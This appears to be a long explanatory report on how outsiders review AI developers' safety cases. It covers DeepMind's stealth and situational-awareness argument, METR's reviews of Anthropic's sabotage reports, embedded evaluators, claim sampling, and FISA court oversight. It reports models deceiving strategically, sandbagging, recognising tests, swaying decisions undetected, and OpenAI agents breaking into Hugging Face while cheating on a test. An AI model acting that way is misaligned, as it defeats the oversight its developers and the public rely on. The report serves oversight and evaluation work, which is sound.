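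Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Losses from the CrowdStrike outage exceed it, but DeepMind might not accept that a costly computer failure significantly harmed humanity. The strength of the counter-example therefore depends partly on a definition of significant harm that the reviewers had to supply themselves.

Under that definition, the CrowdStrike accident refutes the claim about default oversight as DeepMind wrote it. It also weakens the inference that an AI would need top human-level stealth, because a scheming model could submit an equally harmful change and pass it off as a mistake. But the accident shows only that a bad change sometimes gets through, not that a saboteur could get one through on purpose. Companies make huge numbers of changes, and very few cause a disaster. A saboteur would have to find a flaw that does great damage and gets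 past testing, then make it look innocent.

The amount of stealth needed also depends on the harm. A model that could do its damage with one change would need to fool the company only once, while one that meant to falsify safety research for a year would have to keep fooling it, and investigators could catch it after any suspicious result. The accidents are a good reason for DeepMind to lower its stealth threshold where a single change could be disastrous, but they do not show that scheming needs no stealth. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised positions from his bank. His deception is closer to scheming than either accident, and the reviewers would have done better to develop that example.

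The evidence on situational awareness was weak too. DeepMind cited a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, which describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its training and deployment. The report supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but sets no minimum level. DeepMind's other main source, a paper by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers score it. The reviewers concluded that situational awareness is a matter of degree and that nothing DeepMind cited justified "basic" as the threshold.

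### What the tests supported

To weigh the test results, two of the reviewers tried confirmation theory, which is the basis for Assurance 2.0's measures of how strongly a test supports a claim. They gave no numbers, because the probabilities it requires would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They rated the evidence in words instead:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
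| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise that it must change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gives up early or uses tools badly, rather than because it lacks awareness. Among the stealth tests, only those on covering tracks and evading a monitor gave much support to DeepMind's claim. The reviewers counted Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern as weak evidence against it.

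The reviewers found that using confirmation theory helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but they recommend it only if time permits. Their most useful finding from it was that nine of the tests are nearly the same, which a careful reader could notice without probability theory.

### The three counter-cases

In their first counter-case, the reviewers argue that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the two abilities, because the model might have sandbagged and DeepMind gave no argument for relying on behavioural tests alone. Both points are strong. The reviewers add that outside testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that safety-critical industries require. This is true, but it would count against the safety case for any frontier model in a highly critical use.

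The second counter-case is against relying on human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut it down. An AI can produce more than people can read, and every copy of it may share the same flaw. Reviewers get tired and come to trust a system that usually works. If AI also writes the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight meant to contain it. In DeepMind's Decision Sabotage tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. This counter-case is the most convincing of the three, because the first premise depends on oversight and some of the evidence against it comes from DeepMind.

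In the third, the reviewers argue that a developer cannot justify deployment by testing the product alone. It also needs evidence that it controls changes between versions, protects its test software from tampering, and gives somebody the authority to stop a release. A research paper could reasonably leave out most of this evidence. Evidence about changes between versions matters for Gemini 2.5 Pro because DeepMind ran the stealth and awareness tests on the 25 March preview but applied its conclusion to versions up to 17 June.

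The reviewers argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion as stated, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. They published only summaries of the counter-cases, without the detailed diagrams they had drawn for two of them, so readers can't check every step of their reasoning either.

### DeepMind's later use of the argument

The review does not record any comments from DeepMind on the draft. DeepMind addresses the same problems in some of its other documents, though not in reply to the review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published five months before the review, applies the same argument to the company's next major model. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. This time DeepMind checked for sandbagging and found none, although the model sometimes showed that it knew its environment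 was artificial.

External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind replied that the model was very unlikely to cause severe harm because it lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind used this argument to discount a worrying result, but still set no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk. The reviewers' doubts about the first premise therefore also apply to this later release.

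Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ten days before the date on the review. It makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" level, below the critical levels. Once a model reaches that level, DeepMind will periodically assess the residual risk, including from high-risk internal use. This partly addresses two of the reviewers' complaints. But the framework requires a safety case only at critical levels, so a model could reach the tracked level without DeepMind having to write another case about scheming.

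### What outsiders could and could not settle

The published paper was enough to expose gaps in the argument, but the reviewers would have needed internal documents to find out whether DeepMind had filled them elsewhere:

| Question | What the published paper revealed | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the claim rule out? | "Severe harm" has no definition | DeepMind's own threshold, with reasons |
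| Would oversight catch a scheming model? | DeepMind assumed so and gave little evidence | Records of how often overseers catch harmful changes |
| Do the tests represent real use? | Most awareness tests are alike, and all are short | Transcripts, and tests with the model's real tools and memory |
| Where will the model run? | "Internal deployment" | A list of teams, permissions and monitors |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | DeepMind listed defeaters without estimating their risk | A hazard log, risk targets and a residual-risk assessment |
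| Did the case affect the release? | Unclear | The approving body's records |

The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind could have given them, such as the model of the system and the routes to harm. They thought this improved their understanding, but with closer contact with DeepMind they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. Checking the case against the rules of CAE was less useful because it mostly turned up problems they had also found in other ways, such as undefined terms and unresolved defeaters.

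### Recommendations for a reviewer

In the order in which a reviewer could follow them, the main recommendations are:

1. Read the case alone and write down every doubt before discussing it with the other reviewers.
2. Ask which decision the case supports and which risks it leaves out.
3. Get a definition of the harm it rules out, and the reasons for that definition.
4. Get a description of the whole system and the place where it will run, including its tools, its permissions and the people who oversee it.
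5. Ask how long the case is valid and which changes would end it.
6. Ask for the hazard log, risk targets and other engineering records. If the developer can't publish them, ask to see them in confidence.
7. Work out the routes to harm and the rigour they call for, then compare the results with the developer's.
8. Check each step of the argument, list the defeaters, and look for counter-examples to the main assumptions.
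9. Judge how well each test represents real use. Try confirmation theory only if there is time.
10. Decide which parts of the case are weakest and how much risk remains before reading the developer's own assessment.
11. Write counter-cases and ask the developer to answer them.

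## Assessing a decision whose evidence is secret

The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case never saw a hazard log, monitoring records or the approvers' reasons. Developers withhold such evidence because it contains dangerous detail, would weaken their security if published, is a trade secret or is embarrassing. Even a good reason to keep evidence from the public may not justify keeping it from a reviewer.

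The safety case for Larch 2 might include jailbreaks that still work and test questions about making a virus spread more easily. The developer should publish neither, but it can show both to a reviewer who has passed a background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. It can restrict the virology questions to the one reviewer who is a biologist. Governments have given outsiders clearance to see comparable secrets, as the United States did for the Drell panel on nuclear weapons.

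A published description of the monitoring system would help thieves, and it could end up in the training data of a later model that the system has to monitor. Reviewers need the system's design and test results but not its passwords. Training methods are valuable to competitors, so a developer can reasonably turn away a reviewer who also advises a competitor. It should then find another reviewer instead of withholding the evidence from everyone.

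Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold information from reviewers. If the testers had only four days, or a manager overruled an objection, the reviewers need to know, and usually the public should too. Companies rarely give embarrassment as their reason, so a reviewer often has to read the withheld passage to check whether the stated reason is the real one.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the reviewer can conclude | What remains unknown |
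|---|---|---|
| Public text | Whether the published argument is valid and complete | Whether the facts are true, and whether the missing evidence exists |
| Redacted text with marked gaps | How much is missing, and from which steps of the argument | Whether the gaps hide anything important |
| Full text | Whether the redactions are fair, and whether the whole argument holds | Whether the writers reported their evidence accurately |
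| Staff interviews and records | Whether the case matches what staff recorded and remember | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |
| Direct testing of the model | Whether the main results can be reproduced, and what the developer's tests missed | How staff use the model, and whether the safeguards work in practice |
| Continuing presence | Whether the company follows its own rules from week to week | Whatever the contract excludes |

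A reviewer can have a later level without the earlier ones. For instance, an evaluator with API access can test a model without reading the argument for its release. METR (2026) evaluated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API and could read the model's unedited reasoning.

Time also limits what a reviewer can conclude. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, later investigated the incident at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*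 reports that the material included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigation did not cover earlier episodes during training or OpenAI's own response.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that relied on secret evidence. Two concern sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The third concerns the danger that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research.

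| Subject | What METR saw beyond the public text | Judgement of the redactions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Full report, internal review, samples of test data, answers to a checklist, one employee interview | Justified on balance | Agreed that the risk is very low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Appropriate, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage | Agreed that the risk is very low but not negligible |
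| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Internal review, some monitoring results, survey questions | Not judged | Agreed that the risk is very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

In its sabotage reviews, METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. For the research report, METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the evidence it left out, so readers have less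 assurance about that evidence.

METR also found mistakes by asking questions. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that any pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

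To test the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact the volunteers and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but Anthropic set a useful precedent by allowing private interviews.

In 2026, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how much Anthropic's tests could show. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in the alignment tests because the model recognised them as tests. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic privately told METR that its experiment on completing hidden tasks without attracting attention was flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly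 less worried about that ability but more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

The research report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%. Five participants at first gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers could not have discovered from the public report.

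METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the same conclusion and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A similar record of public use also made METR more confident in its 2026 sabotage review. Approvers deciding before a release have no such record, so METR's agreement with these reports doesn't show that the evidence available at that point would have justified approval.

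Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews. If a company can suppress unfavourable reviews, the published ones will make it look better than it deserves. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and it required only that METR reword one minor point. METR also published its assessments from before and after Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see that the corrections to the second sabotage report had resolved two significant issues and six minor ones.

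METR wants companies to be able to remove only confidential information from what it publishes, but it has not always obtained those terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which secret evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A few months later, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

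Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so for the next one.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an outsider cannot learn by querying an API.

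In September 2026, Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators and named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would match the commitment. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. The main terms of the five arrangements are:

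| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | How Anthropic trains and deploys models | Employee-like access; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the measures meant to control them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
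| Transluce, at OpenAI | What OpenAI's alignment tests miss | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. thezvi quotes further terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

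If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken recollections. But it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report if the employee's word is the only evidence, and readers won't know what the employee said.

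The agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

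Given these limits, the OpenAI agreements are much better suited to checking claims about models than claims about the company. To judge whether training rewarded a model for subverting its controls, Apollo mainly needs training data, intermediate versions of the model and computing power, which OpenAI has agreed to provide. An evaluator trying to find out whether managers ignored a warning would need access to internal messages and people that the company had not selected.

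### Checking by sample

An evaluator with full access still can't check everything. Suppose the safety case for Larch 2 makes 200 factual claims, such as test scores, dates and the number of red-teamers. The reviewers can choose some of them at random and compare each with the original record. If a fraction e of the claims are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n claims is approximately:

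```
1 − (1 − e)^n

e = 10%, n = 22      1 − 0.9^22   ≈ 90%
e = 2%,  n = 22      1 − 0.98^22  ≈ 36%
e = 2%,  n = 114     1 − 0.98^114 ≈ 90%
```

A sample of 22 claims will usually reveal errors in a carelessly prepared file, but not in one with only a few errors. If all 22 claims are correct, an error rate much above 10% is unlikely.

The reviewers must choose which claims to check, after the developer has frozen the text. If the developer chose them and 20 of the 200 claims were wrong, it could still pick 22 from the 180 correct ones. A perfect result would be just as likely for a bad file as for a good one, so it would prove almost nothing. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff asked for examples will naturally offer the claims with the best records.

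Random sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous mistake. If only one of the 200 claims is wrong, a sample of 22 has an 11% chance of including it. Reviewers should check every claim the conclusion depends on and take a random sample of the rest. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR pursued the points it considered important, which is a good way to find serious errors but gives no estimate of how often the other claims are wrong.

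A file can also mislead by omission even if every claim in it is true. To detect omissions, reviewers should start from the underlying records and check whether the file accounts for them. About 70% of the Nimrod's hazards were still open or unclassified, so an adviser who drew two hazards at random from the log would have had about a 91% chance of finding at least one that was open or unclassified. For Larch 2, the reviewers could draw jailbreak attempts from the red team's logs and check that the safety case counted each one correctly.

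### Money and other ties

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products to other firms. If Accenture reported that Anthropic's models were unsafe, it could lose income from both the evaluation and the joint business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. NPR found that the press releases announcing the arrangement did not address this conflict of interest.

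There are reasons to pay a large firm. Evaluations are expensive, only a few dozen organisations do them, and Accenture can probably supply more staff than a small non-profit. Companies in other industries pay their own financial auditors, though many countries restrict by law what else those auditors may sell them. The evaluators' letter would apply a similar restriction to AI, which seems reasonable, since Anthropic could still pay for the evaluation itself.

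Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no money from AI companies for its work, but they give it access to secret models and free computing power, and it has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Evaluators can also be biased in the opposite direction, because organisations that raise money to study AI risk have some reason to find it.

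A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who helped review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. In Britain's nuclear sector, a retired employee cannot be a committee's only independent member, and this compromise would suit AI evaluators too.

The larger problem may be that the company can end the relationship with its evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Until then, a company could agree to pay a fixed fee in advance and give up the right to end the contract over a finding it dislikes. OpenAI's rules for *Our first phase of embedded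 assessments* cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which normally restrict moves between an evaluator and the company it has assessed.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed several employees. Two of them linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators, while OpenAI attributed the dismissals to breaches of its information policy. Both accounts could be true, because an honest conversation with an evaluator can breach a policy that forbids staff to share internal information.

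To judge the dispute, an outsider would need the text of the policy, a record of what the employees disclosed and to whom, and examples of how OpenAI treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. OpenAI's explanation would be more credible if it had dismissed people for comparable leaks to friends or journalists, and the employees' account would be more credible if it had usually given such people a warning instead.

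Whatever the reason, other employees may now think it risky to talk to an evaluator, and an absence of complaints is reassuring only if staff believe they can complain safely. In 2025, for example, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about its risk report, and Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage. A company could help by stating in its information policy what employees may tell an evaluator without permission, and by telling the evaluator whenever it dismisses someone who recently spoke to them.

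### Checking without disclosure

Some technical methods let reviewers check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The simplest uses the same kind of hash that identifies frozen files. Before the reviewers draw their sample, the developer gives them a separate hash of each of the 200 claims and its supporting record. The developer should add random characters to each record before hashing it, or an outsider could guess a short claim and test the guess against the hash. When the developer later reveals the 22 chosen records, the reviewers recompute their hashes. A match proves that a record has not changed since the developer hashed it, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start.

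Reviewers can also test a model through an API without getting its weights, but they have to trust that the API runs the same model that customers will use. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, could give better assurance. The developer puts in the model, the reviewers put in secret test questions, and only the score and a signed record of which program ran come out. The reviewers must still trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have broken such protections before. Reviewers also can't tell from the score alone whether the model recognised the test or failed for some trivial reason.

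The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that a particular model got a particular score, without revealing anything else about the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, and researchers have mostly demonstrated the method on models much smaller than frontier models.

An AI system could also read the secret file, answer the reviewers' questions about it and then delete its copy. The Hugging Face investigation gives reason not to rely on this yet. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

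Even if these methods worked perfectly, they could verify only facts that someone can state precisely. They could confirm that Larch 2 refused all 300 jailbreaks, but not that only novices would gain enough from the model to matter. A person with the right expertise has to read the argument for that second claim.

### The reviewer's public statement

Most readers will never see the evidence, so they need to know how much access the reviewer had. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* usefully states that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". AEF-1, the standard behind the 20-day figure for evaluations, also includes questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. The public knows how little time SecureBio had with Astra because SecureBio answered AEF-1's questions.

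For the release of Larch 2 to security firms, a full statement might read:

> We reviewed the decision to offer Larch 2 to 20 security firms for three months. We saw the full safety case, the counter-case and the record of the vote. We also interviewed six employees, four of whom we chose, and tested the model without its filters for 20 working days. The developer refused to show us its contracts with the firms, so we cannot judge how quickly a firm must report a stolen account. After the developer had frozen the text of the safety case, we checked 22 of its 200 factual claims, chosen at random. One was wrong: the red team had used 30 jailbreak techniques, not 40. The developer could remove dangerous details, security details and trade secrets from our public report, but it could not change our conclusions or prevent publication. It removed two passages about its filters, neither of which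 changes our conclusion. It paid us a fixed fee in advance, and we do no other business with it. One of our five reviewers worked there until 2024. The evidence does not support a wider release, but it supports this one if the contracts require firms to report a stolen account within a day.

One error in 22 claims is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 20%, so readers of this statement might ask the reviewers to check more claims. They can also ask the developer why it withheld the contracts, since a confidentiality agreement would normally cover them.

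The reviewer should get the right to make this statement before starting work, because the developer has little reason to grant it after an unfavourable finding. If the developer won't allow one of the lines, the reviewer should keep the heading and write "we may not disclose this" beneath it. If the developer refuses that too, the reviewer should decline the work, because the developer could cite the review as independent approval while hiding its limits.

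## How secret courts and committees have approved surveillance and covert action

People who approve secret work often hear only from those who want to do it. The US government has relied on such approvers for decades, and investigators have opened some of their files. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret wiretaps and searches in national security cases. The 40 Committee, a small group of senior officials, approved the CIA's covert operations abroad until 1976.

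### The surveillance court

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the FBI needs the FISA court's permission to secretly wiretap or search the property of people it suspects of working for a foreign power, including foreign terrorist groups. The Chief Justice appoints the court's eleven federal district judges, who take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time. The judges normally hear only from the government. The target does not know about the application, so nobody is there to dispute the FBI's account of the facts.

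According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), an application sets out facts that give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone, account or property in question. The FBI's director or deputy director certifies that a significant purpose is to gather foreign intelligence and that normal methods could not reasonably obtain it. The Attorney General or a senior deputy then approves the application. If the target is a US person, broadly a citizen or permanent resident, the court's permission lasts up to 90 days, and the government can ask to renew it.

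The court very rarely refuses an application. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a privacy group's table of yearly figures, lists 199 applications and no rejections for 1979. In 2012 the court denied no request for electronic surveillance, though it modified 40 proposed orders (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). Journalists often cited an overall approval rate of more than 99%.

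Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, replied in letters to Congress that this rate counts only final applications. The government normally sends a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff questions the government about the draft and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. If the judge seems likely to refuse, the staff tell the government, which can add information, accept narrower terms, ask for a hearing or drop the application. Applications dropped at this stage are not counted in the statistics. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters.

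This is better evidence of scrutiny than the number of refusals, but Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgement call. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the data was "practically useless" without a better sense of how the court was pushing back. The total would count a judge shortening an order by a month the same as a judge discovering that the FBI had no case.

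Walton also pointed out that ordinary courts refuse criminal wiretaps even less often. From 2008 to 2012, they declined only five of 13,593 requests. A high approval rate may just mean that officials know the standard and don't submit weak requests. But a defendant can later challenge a criminal wiretap in open court and expose errors in the application. Targets of FISA surveillance generally don't get that chance, so the FISA court depends much more on the FBI getting the facts right in its application.

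### The Woods Procedures

In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications from FBI counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, a set of checks meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) describes them as a safeguard in the absence of the usual adversarial process.

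The agent in charge of a case must keep a Woods file, which contains a document to support each factual statement in the application. If the application relies on an informant, the informant's handler or another authorised person must confirm what it says about the informant's reliability. For a renewal, the agent must recheck the old facts and check the new ones. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form affirming that the file supports every statement.

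In safety case terms, a Woods file links the lowest-level claims to their evidence. The Woods procedures do not require anyone to challenge the argument built on those claims or to look for facts the application left out.

The procedures failed in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of acting for Russia. The court approved an application to monitor him and then three renewals. In December 2019, the Inspector General reported significant errors or omissions in all four. The applications relied partly on Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and overstated how much of his past information the FBI had corroborated. The Woods Procedures required the agents to show this description to Steele's FBI handler, but they did not, and he told investigators that he would not have approved it.

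The FBI also kept relying on Steele in the renewals after his main source contradicted him on several critical points. The Justice Department later concluded that at least two of the four applications had not established probable cause. The judges had approved both because the documents they saw did not reveal these problems.

### How common the errors were

To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the Inspector General's staff visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 of the more than 700 applications those offices had submitted over five years. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four applications, and for three of them it did not know whether one had ever existed. In all 25 others, the staff found statements that seemed wrong or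 lacked proper support. They counted about 20 problems per application on average, and about 65 in the worst.

These counts overstate the number of false statements, because the staff looked for support only in each application's Woods file. After the FBI and the Department's lawyers searched other records, the Department reported to the court 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. In another 209 instances, adequate support existed but the agent had not put it in the file. The Inspector General also found that at least 183 of the more than 7,000 Woods files the FBI should have had were missing or incomplete.

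The 209 errors varied greatly in seriousness:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material, by the Department's own judgement | 4 | The application stated that the target supported an organisation, but left out evidence that the target's remarks were meant to provoke the police |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | The application had the target returning from a country of concern; the file had the target returning from a different continent |
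| Wrong date | 42 | The application dated a review of records to November 2015; the file dated it to July |
| Typing error | 38 | "Will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | The application attributed information to a relative of the target, without evidence |
| Wrong source | 15 | The application credited social media with information from an informant |

The Department considered only four of the 209 errors material, meaning capable of influencing the court's decision on probable cause, and concluded that none had undermined that decision. The FBI added that it had flagged only 64, or 2.4%, of the roughly 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it rechecked. This is a fair point, since the other statements survived a hostile check. The Inspector General had also chosen the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, so their error rate is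 not a reliable estimate for the rest.

But the Department was judging its own mistakes, and the FBI's field offices, which the court relies on to report their own errors, judged them even more leniently. In 30 instances, a field office told the Inspector General that a statement was not an error, and the Department's lawyers later reported it to the court as one. One office dismissed an omission as "subjective" and immaterial before the lawyers decided it was material.

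### Why internal checks did not correct them

The FBI and the Department had been checking samples of applications for years. The Inspector General read 34 of their reports, which covered 42 applications from the same eight offices and listed about 390 problems. The reviewers had not treated any of these as material. They had also told field offices in advance which applications they would check, so agents had time to find missing documents. Nobody at FBI headquarters had analysed the results to see which mistakes recurred.

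Supervisors had signed the forms, but the Inspector General found almost no other evidence that they had read the files. Agents and supervisors who have worked on a case for months think they know the facts, and he warned that confirmation bias could lead them to accept a statement without looking for a supporting document. He recommended that the FBI consider having someone who isn't working on the case verify the file.

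One field office complained that agents were wasting effort on "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of concentrating on material facts. The complaint has some merit, because an agent could have documented every sentence about Page perfectly and still left out what Steele's source had told the FBI. However, an agent who decides in advance which facts are material will probably check the inconvenient ones least.

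The same problem can recur in a correction, as it did in the FBI's response to the missing files. In November 2020, the Department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods files. It did not mention that field offices had found at least 179 of them missing or incomplete and had to reassemble them in whole or in part. The statement was technically true, but it left the court unable to judge how badly the procedures had failed.

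### Advisers and audits

In 2013, FISA gave the court no way to invite outsiders' views, as Walton told Congress. The USA FREEDOM Act changed this in 2015 by providing for outside advisers, mostly lawyers with security clearances. After the Inspector General's report on the Page case, the court appointed one to assess the government's planned reforms.

On 10 January 2020, the government described 12 corrective actions for FISA applications. Five days later, the adviser replied that they were insufficient and proposed others. The government then agreed to further changes, including having field agents swear to the facts in an application. Managers at headquarters had previously done this, typically without detailed knowledge of the case. This is only one episode, but it suggests that someone whose job is to find fault can get concessions quickly, even from an agency that has just promised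 to reform. However, the adviser assessed procedures and did not check the facts about any particular target.

The Department's lawyers also stopped telling field offices beforehand which applications they would audit. In May 2020, they began examining a sample of applications for material omissions, which do not show up in a Woods file. The FBI got permission to create its own auditing office and issued new rules on keeping files. When the Inspector General published the full audit in September 2021, he considered five of its ten recommendations complete.

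All 29 applications were older than these reforms, so the audit cannot show whether the reforms worked. Since 2015, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has had to publish the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which gives the number of applications that the court granted, modified or denied and the advisers it appointed. These statistics don't answer the question either, because a court that modifies fewer applications might be receiving better ones or reading them less carefully. To find out, somebody would have to repeat the Inspector General's check on a random sample of recent applications and publish the error rate.

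### The 40 Committee

The FBI needs the court's approval even for wiretaps it considers minor, whereas the CIA could skip outside approval for covert operations it considered minor. From 1949 to 1952, the CIA's director approved 81 projects on his own authority after consulting other departments. From 1955, the agency's covert action programmes needed approval from a group of senior officials, but the rules on which projects to submit were vague. The group was first called the Special Group, then the 303 Committee, and from 1970 the 40 Committee.

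The committee's members were the president's national security assistant, senior officials from the State and Defense Departments, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the CIA's director. The director decided which projects to submit and then helped judge them. According to a CIA memorandum, his choice of what to submit depended on his "value judgments" until 1963. Under later rules, he had to consider a project's political sensitivity and cost, but the decision was still his.

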